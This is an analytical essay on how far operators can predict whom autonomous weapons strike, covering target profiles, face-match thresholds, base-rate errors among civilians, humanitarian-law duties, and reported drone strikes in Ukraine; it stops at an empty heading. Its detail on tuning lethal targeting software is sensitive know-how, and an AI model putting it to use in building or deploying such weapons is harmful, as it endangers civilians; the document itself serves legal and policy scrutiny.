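# How far operators can predict and control whom an autonomous weapon attacks

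## How an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target

An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without further human intervention. Warships have carried autonomous guns that shoot down incoming missiles since the early 1980s, and some loitering munitions (a cross between a missile and a drone) can hunt enemy radars in the same way. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines these weapons mainly by what triggers a strike. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the trigger is a signal from the surroundings that fits a general description of a target. No person chooses the particular target at that moment, so the operator, who activates or supervises the weapon, has to judge beforehand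 what it will do.

Suppose a commander wants to attack one named fighter, whom intelligence officers expect in a market street this afternoon. The commander authorises a small armed drone that carries a camera and a photograph of the fighter's face. The operator enters the street and a one-hour window and launches the drone, and nobody approves the shot after that. The commander intends the drone to strike the fighter, but the operator can truthfully say only that it will strike the first person in that street, within that hour, whose image comes close enough to the photograph.

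The case is invented, and most weapons in service differ from it in almost every respect. They attack missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human operator watches nearly all of them in real time. In a working paper of August 2026, the ICRC (2026) still used the words "if developed" about autonomous weapons against people. The report most often cited as evidence that such weapons already exist came from a United Nations panel, which described the use of Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 and said they had a "fire, forget and find" capability. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) cautions that the panel's account does not establish that the munitions ran the whole target selection process on board.

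### From sensor to strike

Armed forces call the chain of actions that ends in an attack the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or the kill chain. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021) traces how the United States automated one link after another from the 1940s onwards, beginning with a torpedo that homed in on the sound of German submarines. Richard Moyes reduces the chain to sensor, analysis and force in *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons. Most of the mistakes that concern an operator happen during analysis.

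A sensor first measures heat, light, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio waves, depending on the weapon, and turns the measurement into data. The drone over the market has a camera, so it receives only a grid of coloured points. That grid does not include the fighter's name, his rank, or whether he laid down his rifle this morning. Every later step works from the sensor's data.

The software next detects possible targets by separating them from the background, in this case by marking the parts of the image that contain a face. A person it fails to detect cannot become a target, or be counted as a bystander if the weapon has a function for counting bystanders.

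The software then has to determine what it has detected. Classification assigns the detected object to a category, such as a person, a lorry or a certain type of radar. Identification matches it to one individual. A face recognition system does this by converting each detected face and the reference photograph into lists of numbers, then calculating a similarity score that measures how close the two lists are.

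The weapon compares that result with its target profile, the set of sensed conditions under which it will apply force. The profile in the market might require a position inside the street, a time inside the hour, and a similarity score above a fixed value, called the threshold. Landmines have a cruder threshold, based on weight, and anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines differ mainly in where it is set. In Article 36's example, an anti-personnel mine may go off under anything heavier than 10 kilograms, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than 150 kilograms.

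The drone's designers choose the threshold. If they set it high, the drone will mistake few strangers for the fighter, but it may fail to recognise him in poor light. If they set it low, the drone will find him more often but will also accept more people who are not him. Engineers call accepting a stranger a false match and failing to recognise the right person a false non-match. As long as some strangers score higher against the photograph than the fighter does in poor conditions, no threshold can eliminate both errors.

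Once the conditions are met, the weapon attacks. If several potential targets qualify at once, it may also have to rank them. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, is a simple example of the whole sequence. According to Sari, it flies into an area its operators have defined, searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of known hostile signatures, and attacks the source of any match without human confirmation.

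A person who supervises the weapon may still be able to call off the attack, an arrangement specialists call a "human on the loop". According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), that person needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a working means of doing so, such as a permanent radio link. These conditions are hard to meet. Air defence systems with human supervisors have shot down friendly aircraft before anyone could deactivate them. The United States developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a loitering weapon that could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it. According to Work, defence officials thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or flight time grew. A data link would have allowed a human check, but it would have added cost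 and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

Designers can also build a check into the profile, so that the weapon holds fire when it senses something such as a medical emblem next to the target. Article 36 objects that this reverses the legal presumption that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, because the weapon spares only those civilians its sensors can recognise.

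### What a target profile can describe

A target profile always approximates the intended targets. Article 36 illustrates this with two overlapping circles, one for the things the commander wants to attack and one for the things that will trigger the weapon. The part of the second circle outside the first represents misidentifications, the people and objects that the weapon will treat as targets although they are not. The size of that part depends heavily on whether the profile describes an object, a class of person or an individual.

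Radar emissions make a fairly good target profile. A radar has to emit to work, few other things emit in the same pattern, and an enemy military radar is a lawful target by its nature, which does not change over time. Much the same was true of CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979 that was moored in deep water and listened for one type of acoustic signature. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. In Work's assessment, the risk of an unintended engagement was extremely low. That seems right, but it was due as much to the empty sea around the mine as to its target profile.

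"Armed fighter" is a far worse description for a machine because no sensor measures membership of an armed group. Designers have to use stand-ins, such as a rifle-shaped object, a style of clothing or a pattern of movement, and civilians can match any of these. Fighters can also stop being lawful targets within seconds, by surrendering or falling wounded. Article 36 doubts that any marker of combatant identity could be reliable where civilians are present. It also warns that officials can easily come to rely on crude markers, as when the United States reportedly counted men of military age as combatants in evaluating its drone strikes.

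Using a face makes the target profile narrower, because a face belongs to one person and stays with him. This appeals to a commander who wants to harm nobody else. But a face does not show what a person is doing. A drone could correctly identify a fighter who is standing with his hands up, and attacking him would be unlawful. If the drone misidentifies its target, the person killed in the fighter's place is someone whose image happened to resemble his, and whom the operator had no reason to think about.

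A very narrow profile is useful against few targets and misses some of them, while a crude one finds its targets more easily but also hits other things, so the commander has to be stricter about where and when to use it. In both cases, Article 36 argues, the commander must know everything that falls within the profile, including unintended things. If a weapon that homes in on engine heat has passed all its tests on armoured vehicles but was never tested on buses, the commander does not yet know whether it would also attack buses.

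### Weapons, advisers and the problem of the named man

Armed forces already use a good deal of software in choosing targets, and most of it is not part of an autonomous weapon. Decision-support systems sort intelligence and make suggestions to people. Project Maven, an American programme, detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks telephone, image and location data to propose targets. At least one human decision comes between these systems' output and any use of force, and Sari treats this as the dividing line between them and autonomous weapons. He adds that the human decision can be little more than a confirmation. In such cases the operator still differs in law from the operator of an autonomous weapon, but perhaps not very much in practice.

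People do much of the selecting before an autonomous weapon takes off. In NATO's procedure, staff nominate candidates, gather intelligence on them, check whether they are lawful targets, rank them and approve some. Just before the attack, those carrying it out must establish that the person or object in front of them is the approved target. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over mainly these last steps. In the market street example, people chose the fighter, studied him and cleared him for attack, but left the weapon to judge whether the man it detects is that fighter.

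The operator of such a drone has the same difficulty foreseeing the result whether or not the drone is classed as autonomous. Some officials would say it is not, because the operator selected the fighter. American policy calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A draft definition that the chair of the United Nations expert group circulated in June 2026 likewise left out systems for which personnel determine the specific target. This exclusion makes sense for a missile aimed at a known radar in a known place, but it suits the market case poorly, because the operator has supplied a name and a photograph and the drone must examine perhaps hundreds of passers-by and reject all but one. Sari takes selection to mean choosing among alternatives by some criterion, and in that sense the drone is selecting.

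The difficulty is that the operator of an autonomous weapon specifies what to attack and sets limits on area and duration, but the exact time and place of the strike depend on events. With a gun or an ordinary bomb, someone chooses a time and place because the target is there. Article 36 calls this applying force to a "where and when", as opposed to a "what". If the fighter comes early, the autonomous weapon strikes early. If he stops at the tea stall, the explosion happens there, among whoever is drinking tea. If he stays at home, there may be no strike, or the weapon may strike somebody else.

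An operator's assumptions can also become outdated between launch and attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a house that is a lawful target only while enemy troops are using it. A gunner watching the house can notice when they leave, but an operator who launched a weapon forty minutes ago is relying on what was true at launch, unless the weapon can sense the change.

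### Three duties, and who bears them

Most of the debate about these weapons concerns three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Boulanin and colleagues set them out as follows.

Under the rule of distinction, parties to a conflict may attack only combatants and military objectives, and must at all times distinguish them from civilians and civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Combatants who are wounded, sick or surrendering are protected too.

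Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. No formula converts civilian harm into military advantage, so people have to weigh the two.

Under the rules on precautions in attack, those responsible must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong.

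All three bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, who in the market case are the commander and the operator. Like a rifle, the drone cannot break the law, and nobody can transfer responsibility to it.

Lawyers disagree about when those responsible must have done their duty. The ICRC holds that an attack begins at activation. Since no human takes part after that, the commander and the operator must satisfy themselves beforehand that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, whoever triggers it and wherever and whenever it happens. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. It is hard to see how anyone could meet this strict test in a busy market. The ICRC concludes that people can meet it only by limiting the targets, the place and the duration until few outcomes remain possible.

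Sari, by contrast, argues that the duty to verify targets applies to the actual person under attack, so it continues until somebody or something has identified that person. If an operator confirms at 2:00 that the fighter is a lawful target, the man whom the drone targets at 2:40 must still be verified. On this view, the operator cannot complete the duty by activating the weapon, and the machine must do some of the verification. Whether the law permits this is disputed, because the ICRC insists that people may never delegate legal assessments. Sari's reading seems to describe better what happens in the street, while the ICRC's tells the operator what to do before launch, the only time the operator can be sure of being able to act. Under either reading, the operator has to predict whom the weapon will attack.

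### Reliable on average, unpredictable in one street

How well operators can forecast what an autonomous weapon will do depends on several properties that people tend to confuse. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) that has supplied much of the vocabulary, examines two of them. Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what the system will do in a particular situation, and understandability is how well a person can grasp why the system does what it does. *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's press release for the study, complained that diplomats had never made clear what role either property should play in applying the law.

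Predicting whom a weapon will attack is different from understanding how it works. An operator may learn from long experience that a drone ignores people in wide hats, and predict this correctly without knowing why it does so. Anyone can fully understand how a landmine works and still be unable to predict who will step on it.

Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, stress that both properties vary with the operator's capacity to understand the system and with the place where it operates. The same drone can be predictable to its test engineers over a firing range and unpredictable to a tired corporal over a town.

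The ICRC defines reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as a measure of how the system will perform in a given circumstance. It distinguishes between predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowing how the weapon works, and in the broad sense, which is knowing what will result from using it. A landmine can be perfectly reliable, because it always explodes under the set weight, and perfectly predictable in the narrow sense, because everyone knows that weight sets it off. It is still highly unpredictable in the broad sense. So is a radar-hunting munition that never malfunctions, because its operator does not know which radar it will find, when it will find it, or who will be standing beside it.

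Whether an autonomous weapon hits a military target depends partly on what else is in the area. Suppose that the munition described earlier, which homes in on engine heat, strikes once and never breaks down. Four enemy armoured vehicles and sixteen civilian lorries are moving about the area, and each is equally likely to come into view first. The chance that the munition hits a military vehicle is 4/(4 + 16), or one in five. Without the lorries, it would be certain to hit a military vehicle, even though its reliability would be the same. Article 36 notes more generally that, for a weapon that strikes once, the odds of hitting the right thing may depend directly on how many wrong things are nearby.

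An average can hide how much a weapon's error rate varies with its surroundings. In a hypothetical trial, the market drone flies 1,000 missions with the right man always present and picks the wrong person in 10 of them, which makes it 99 per cent reliable overall. But if 900 of those missions take place in nearly empty streets without an error, all 10 errors occur in the 100 missions in crowded streets, where the drone is wrong one time in ten. An operator who relied on the overall figure in a crowded market would underestimate the error rate by a factor of ten.

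Even an accurate error rate doesn't let an operator predict whether a particular mission will strike the wrong person. At an error rate of one in ten, and if missions are independent of each other, the chance of at least one wrong strike in ten missions is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A commander can use that figure to compare weapons and to estimate the harm from a month of such missions. But the outcome of a single mission depends on who comes down the street, in what order and in what light, and above all on whether the fighter is there. If he stayed at home, anyone the drone strikes is the wrong person, and a trial record built up with the right man always present doesn't apply to that mission.

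Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, describe predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. The answer will never be certain, because, as IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* notes, nothing short of a law of physics is absolutely predictable. The same paper treats degrees of predictability as, in theory, probabilities. Any such probability depends on the facts it is conditioned on, so the operator needs to know enough about the street where the weapon will be used to condition on the right ones.

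The best argument for these weapons is that they could reduce misidentification. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible. People made most of those errors, and he expects better software to reduce them. He may well be right, and fewer errors would mean fewer deaths. But the duty to verify a target applies to each person targeted, so a low error rate over many engagements does not fulfil that duty in the next one.

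Meaningful human control is the standard that people with adequate knowledge and power to act must determine a weapon's use and effects. Some governments prefer other terms, such as "appropriate levels of human judgement", and theorists dispute what makes control meaningful. Boulanin and colleagues find that the rival terms all require people to exert some control over the use of force in specific attacks, but that there is disagreement over how and when. In their view, the law requires at least that the user be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects in the attack at hand and able to limit them. Article 36 argues that people cannot control a weapon they do not understand, because they cannot predict what it will do.

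Knowing a weapon's failure rate only partly satisfies that standard. Spazian and colleagues call this difficulty a paradox of "known unknowns". All autonomous systems fail, so anyone who launches one has reason to expect harm at some point, but it may be impossible to hold a person responsible for a particular failure that nobody could have specifically anticipated. The operator of the drone over the market can know that it will eventually kill a stranger but can't tell whether it will do so today.

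## Engagement decisions when civilians are present

Before launching a drone into a market street where civilians are present, the operator has to determine whether the person it strikes will be a lawful target and, if so, whether the strike will still be permissible given who is standing around him. The drone may correctly identify a fighter but also kill the family at the next stall, or it may strike a civilian standing alone in an empty yard.

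A machine would need different information to determine a person's status than to determine whether a strike is permissible. For the first, it would have to sense who the person is, what he is doing and whether he can still fight. For the second, it would have to count everyone within reach of the explosion, including people behind a wall or under an awning, and compare the likely harm with the military advantage, which no sensor measures.

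### Signs that do not settle a person's status

A uniform is the most useful sign that someone is a soldier. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they can never comply with the law. He argues that when regular armies fight each other, telling soldiers from civilians is largely a matter of recognising objects, and that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. But army medics, chaplains and soldiers who have just surrendered also wear uniforms, and the law generally protects them from attack. In many wars, some fighters also dress like civilians.

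A rifle does not reliably identify a fighter because, as Wood acknowledges, civilians in failed states and civil wars may need to go about armed and can look exactly like fighters. What a person does with weapons can be just as ambiguous. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals arms from a military base. The theft would look the same on camera whatever his motive, but he keeps his protection from attack if he steals for his own gain and loses it if he steals to help the other side, because he is then taking a direct part in hostilities.

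Other signs wrongly suggest that a person is harmless. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of someone receiving help from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. An observer who concluded from this that the patient was a civilian would be right only by luck, because the charity also treats fighters. A lookout, or someone who directs mortar fire by mobile phone, may be taking a direct part in hostilities without a visible weapon. Members of an organised armed group who fight for it continuously are lawful targets even when they are doing nothing hostile.

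Wood would deal with this by deliberately narrowing the target profile. The weapon would treat anyone without a uniform as a civilian until its sensors detected that person aiming or using a weapon against friendly forces or legally protected people. Wood accepts that it would miss the lookout. The narrow profile is a good answer to the claim that machines can never apply the rule of distinction, and it would suit a gun that defends a fixed post. It would be much less useful to a commander who wants a drone to search a market for fighters, since most fighters there are not shooting at anyone. Even with this profile, the weapon could wrongly attack a shopkeeper who fires at looters.

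Surrender is harder still to recognise, because soldiers have no single agreed way to do it. The ICRC notes that Canada and the United States, among others, understand a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France understand it as surrender. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may also produce much the same sensor data as one about to aim it. Wood replies that the law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so attackers need not guess at anyone's state of mind. He argues that machines can recognise the usual gestures, and cites South Korean sentry systems that reportedly do so already. But those systems guard fixed positions, where a person approaching has some reason to expect a challenge, while a fighter in a town may not know that a drone is watching him.

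The ICRC doubts that any general target profile could cover all the ways in which people show that they are out of the fight. A wounded soldier may lie still, thrash in pain, or crawl towards enemy lines to get treatment. Wood relies on the Rendulic rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War and says that courts should judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Infantry clearing a trench can often see that a man is unconscious, but a pilot strafing it usually can't, and the law does not require the pilot to. Wood would hold an autonomous weapon with limited sensors to a standard more like the pilot's.

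That argument is incomplete, because the commander who chose the weapon also chose how little anyone would know about the people it strikes. In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse failing to take precautions that were feasible in the circumstances, including those a different weapon would have allowed. Both sides agree that a commander who used such weapons in a way that left no enemy soldier any chance of surviving would be denying quarter, which the law forbids.

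### How the number of civilians changes the forecast

Even if engineers have measured how often a drone's software mistakes civilians for fighters, an operator can predict little from that error rate without knowing roughly how many civilians and how many fighters are in the area. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the software flags 95 per cent of the fighters it examines and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilians.

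| People in the area | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fighters, 990 civilians | 9.5 | 19.8 | about 68% |
| 10 fighters, 50 civilians | 9.5 | 1.0 | about 10% |
| no fighters, 990 civilians | 0 | 19.8 | 100% |

The software is the same in all three cases. In a crowd of 1,000 people that includes 10 fighters, it wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 990 civilians, or about 20 people, and correctly flags 95 per cent of the fighters, or nine or ten. About two thirds of the people it flags are therefore civilians. People who hear only that a test is "95 per cent accurate" tend to overlook the base rate, which here is the proportion of fighters in the crowd. Engineers could reduce the civilian share of those flagged to 10 per cent by cutting the false alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. An officer could achieve the same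 by using the drone where the 10 fighters are among only about 50 civilians. The same arithmetic applies to a drone that searches for one face, since nearly everybody it examines is someone else.

Enlarging the search area usually makes the forecast worse. Intelligence officers may have good grounds to think that ten fighters are in a district. If the operator doubles the area to be safe, and this adds 990 civilians but no fighters, the expected number of civilians flagged doubles to about 40, and their share of all people flagged rises to about 81 per cent.

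A longer search has a similar effect, because more people pass through and the software examines each of them more often. If it looked at every civilian ten times, and each look had an independent 2 per cent chance of error, it would flag about 18 per cent of them at least once. In the crowded case, civilians would then make up about 95 per cent of everyone flagged. Real errors are not independent (a man whose umbrella looks like a rifle will probably look armed every time), so the true increase would be smaller. Designers can also require several consistent readings before the weapon acts, but this doesn't prevent errors that repeat, such as mistaking the umbrella for a rifle.

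People also move after activation. If the ten fighters leave before the drone arrives, the drone still flags about twenty people, all of them civilians (last row of the table). The ICRC warns that such changes become more likely, and larger, as the area grows and the operation lasts longer. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues also treat long range and long duration as sources of danger, partly because a distant operator knows less about the situation and has less time to react.

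The 2 per cent would vary with what people in the area are wearing and carrying. A figure from a trial among unarmed walkers may be far too low for a street of hardware stalls, where half the customers are carrying something long and thin. In *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* (2024), Wood argues that reliability figures should guide particular uses of a weapon and will seldom justify a general verdict on the weapon.

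### Weighing harm to bystanders in advance

Even when the target is lawful, someone has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The ICRC argues that a human must make this judgement for each attack, because both the harm and the advantage depend on when and where the weapon strikes. The expected harm depends on who is nearby, and it includes foreseeable indirect harm, such as harm to patients if a strike cuts the power to a hospital. The military advantage can shrink or disappear as the battle changes. The ICRC therefore applies its test of every possible strike to proportionality too, and that test is especially hard to meet in a city.

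How much of an operation a commander should weigh at once is also disputed. Several states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, assess the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts this within limits. If a force launches several radar-hunting munitions in one assault on an air defence system, the commander may judge each strike in the context of that assault. But if a single weapon makes several unrelated strikes during a long patrol, the commander has to weigh each one separately.

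Wood believes that people can make good enough estimates beforehand, and illustrates this with an invented case. An enemy command centre stands in a city, beside an office building where a few dozen people work. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, are usually inside the centre with the soldiers. Wood supposes that destroying the centre is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker could drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less so. The attacker knows that the drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, and expects it to kill all the soldiers and three to five of the civilians. Wood concludes that using the bomb would be illegal because of the duty to minimise civilian harm.

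The two weapons differ in how they would kill civilians, as well as in how many they would kill. The bomb would kill a cleaner because she was near the target, whereas the drone would select her and shoot her. Wood argues that a machine does not make decisions, so the only attack is the one the human attacker carries out, and its target is the command centre. But the ICRC counts each time the weapon selects and engages a person as a separate attack, which must comply with every rule. On that view, the shots at the cleaners are attacks on civilians, which a low death toll does not excuse.

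The disagreement depends largely on how much of a deployment counts as one attack, which international lawyers have not settled. The ICRC's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of making a civilian the object of attack. But it could leave the attacker with a bomb that kills about twice as many civilians.

The ICRC and Wood also disagree about vehicles. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Wood thinks an anti-tank weapon that might strike construction machinery could still be lawful if destroying the tanks is critical and the attacker lacks a more discriminate weapon.

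The forecast of three to five deaths in Wood's case is possible because the attacker knows how many civilians work in the building, what sort of objects they carry, and how the drone responds to those objects. The walls also keep other people out during the attack. Hardly any of this is true of a market street, where the same drone might shoot nobody or a dozen people carrying brooms.

A limit on civilian deaths that people set in advance also relies on facts that can change after launch. If the limit is twenty deaths because senior enemy officers are at the target, it stays at twenty even if they drive away, although much of the advantage that justified it has gone. A cautious commander could set the limit to suit the least valuable target and the busiest moment likely while the weapon is active, which in a town would often mean zero. The weapon would then have to detect every civilian within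 reach of its explosion, and it would miss people hidden from its sensors, such as those under an awning.

### The Red Cross proposal and the case against it

In its position paper of December 2025, the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. It would limit other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, whose status seldom changes between launch and strike. A weapon that searches for civilian lorries taking soldiers to the front could easily strike similar lorries carrying civilians away from the fighting, whereas one that searches for a certain type of military submarine by its sound is much less likely to attack a merchant ship.

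Restricting the type of target does not protect bystanders, since a weapon limited to tanks could still attack one parked outside a school. The ICRC therefore also proposes confining autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and limiting the area and duration of their use and the number of strikes.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed treaty language for the ban, which the United Nations expert group's draft did not include at that point. The text covers any such weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact would trigger, or whose target profile represents a person. This resembles the 1997 treaty that banned anti-personnel mines but left anti-vehicle mines lawful. The ICRC added that police forces, armed groups and criminals might also acquire these weapons. It has consistently argued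 that a ban works best if states agree to it before anyone develops the weapon.

The United States, by contrast, holds that autonomy could reduce the misidentification of targets and make potential harm to civilians easier to detect. Cherry and Johnson describe this position in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Both were officers teaching law at the US Naval War College, and Cherry had been on the American delegation to the expert group. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) had earlier argued in *Out of the Loop* that a ban might deprive armies of weapons that would harm fewer civilians than existing ones do. They also argued that a general ban is unnecessary because the law, in their view, already forbids some conceivable autonomous weapons and would severely limit the use of others.

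These arguments are about potential, and Schmitt and Thurnher wrote when, by their own account, no such weapon had got past the design stage. A machine does not need to shoot first to save its own life, but whether civilians would be safer also depends on what the autonomous weapon replaces. Wood's drone compares well with a bomb that flattens the building, but it might compare badly with the same drone flown by a pilot who can recognise a mop. The ICRC argues that the rules on precautions may oblige a force to use the piloted version if it feasibly can.

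The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, which requires deciding how much predictability is enough. Blanchard and colleagues point out that predictability is a matter of degree. They would assess it together with other risk factors, such as the size of the explosive charge and the number of civilians nearby, so a very unpredictable weapon with negligible effects might be acceptable under certain conditions.

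Two of the same researchers, Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo, took a stricter position in a 2022 paper. According to Wood's summary, they argued that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable and so cannot count as discriminate. Wood objects that they define autonomous weapons as those that can learn or do something similar, whereas many existing autonomous weapons are extremely predictable. He is right about the definition, but the drone in the table does not learn, and its operator still could not predict whom it would strike without a fair idea of who was in the street. Wood's own test, whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission, leads to much the same conclusion.

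### Strikes near civilians in Ukraine

There is little battlefield evidence, and much of it comes from one side in the Russia-Ukraine war. In the best documented case, on 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The explosion killed a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI Guided Russian Drones Have Reported Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

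Most of what is publicly known about the strike comes from a single *New York Times* report of 24 August. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relays that report, Russian operators sent the drone towards that particular petrol station and left the final choice of target to software trained to recognise propane tanks. Several headlines, including Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), called the drone fully autonomous, which understates how much the operators had already decided.

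The evidence is firmest on the drone's hardware. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators found an Nvidia computing module in the wreckage, with unencrypted object-recognition code that they could read. This establishes what the drone was equipped to do, but the conclusion that the software chose the final target comes from the Ukrainian military and its investigators, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian news agency story. They are well placed to know, having examined wreckage from several attacks, but they are also a party to the war.

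If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone failed to reach the object that the operators had decided to attack, and the three victims were near that object. On that account, the software did not cause their deaths by mistaking a person for something else, and recognising propane tanks more accurately would not necessarily have saved them. The ICRC's proposed limits would have ruled out the mission both because a petrol station is not a military objective by nature and because there were civilians around it.

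A second Russian drone, the V2U, may have attacked people directly. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes a drone that finds, recognises and attacks targets without a communication link, and that has struck groups of people at markets. If true, this would be close to the case that worries the ICRC most. But the entry is a machine-written summary of a press article, so it is weak evidence that software rather than a person chose to attack the people in those markets.

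Ukraine has used such weapons too. In 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described a test two years earlier in which soldiers sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front line. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Operators later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". This is the manufacturer's account, and it doesn't mention civilians. His remark, taken literally, is a confident prediction that everyone in the area will die. It could justify a launch only if the commander knew that nobody there was a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender.

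Operators in this war may also have little test data to rely on. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from a Washington research institute, found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the software can run on cheap chips and be changed quickly. Because the software changes so often, an error rate measured in the spring is probably a poor guide to the version used in the summer.

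### What the operator has to be able to answer

Wood and the ICRC disagree about most of this, but both expect users of an autonomous weapon to know its limits where they will use it. When civilians are nearby, an operator who cannot answer the following questions has no sound basis for predicting whom the weapon will harm.

- How many civilians will be in the area while the weapon is active, and how good is that estimate?
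- Which people, vehicles and everyday objects there could match the target profile, and has anyone tested the weapon on them?
- How much worse does it perform at night, in bad weather, or when the enemy is trying to deceive its sensors?
- What will it do if a person raises his hands or falls wounded after it has selected him?
- How far does the explosion reach, and can the sensors detect people within that distance who are indoors or under cover?
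- What could change between activation and the strike that would make the attack unlawful, and would the weapon or anybody supervising it notice?
- Does the weapon abort when a civilian enters the blast area, how late can it still do so, and where do the drone and its explosive come down if it does?

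## People who resemble the target

A drone that searches for one fighter's face should ignore almost everybody in the market street, including people who carry tools or dress like fighters. It could still mistake someone who looks like him for him, such as a brother, a cousin or a stranger with similar features. To predict such a mistake, the operator has to know how the software measures resemblance and who is likely to walk past.

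### How software compares two faces

Face recognition software represents a face as a list of numbers called a template. The software first adjusts the image of the face to a standard size and position. A neural network, a program trained on very large numbers of labelled photographs, then produces the template. Training moves the templates of one person's photographs closer together and those of different people further apart.

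A similarity score between two templates means little by itself because each algorithm has its own scale. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Grother, who works on face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One company's algorithm gave them 6803.72 and another's gave them 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high with either algorithm. An algorithm from 2014 gave the same pictures 2521, a score that nearly half of all pairs of different people would have reached.

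NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that two faces have a 95 per cent chance of belonging to the same person. The threshold for declaring a match is specific to one algorithm, and often to one version of it. An operator who keeps the old threshold after a software update may change the weapon's error rate without knowing it.

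Engineers describe a threshold by the error rates it produces. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between images of different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below it.

In this invented example, the fighter scores 0.80 in sunlight and 0.62 under an awning, while his brother scores 0.68. At a threshold of 0.75, the drone rejects the brother but misses the fighter whenever he is under the awning. At 0.60, it recognises the fighter in both places but would also attack the brother. At 0.65, it makes both mistakes. Whoever sets the threshold must choose between letting the fighter escape and putting his brother at risk. Better software helps only if it separates their scores.

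How often facial recognition software misidentifies people can depend on the threshold its users set for a match. *The impact of gender and race bias in AI*, an ICRC blog post that does not necessarily reflect the organisation's position, recounts that the American Civil Liberties Union once used Amazon's software to compare members of the US Congress with 25,000 police photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon replied that the testers had used a threshold of 80 per cent, when it recommended 95 per cent for police work.

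### One photograph and ten thousand passers-by

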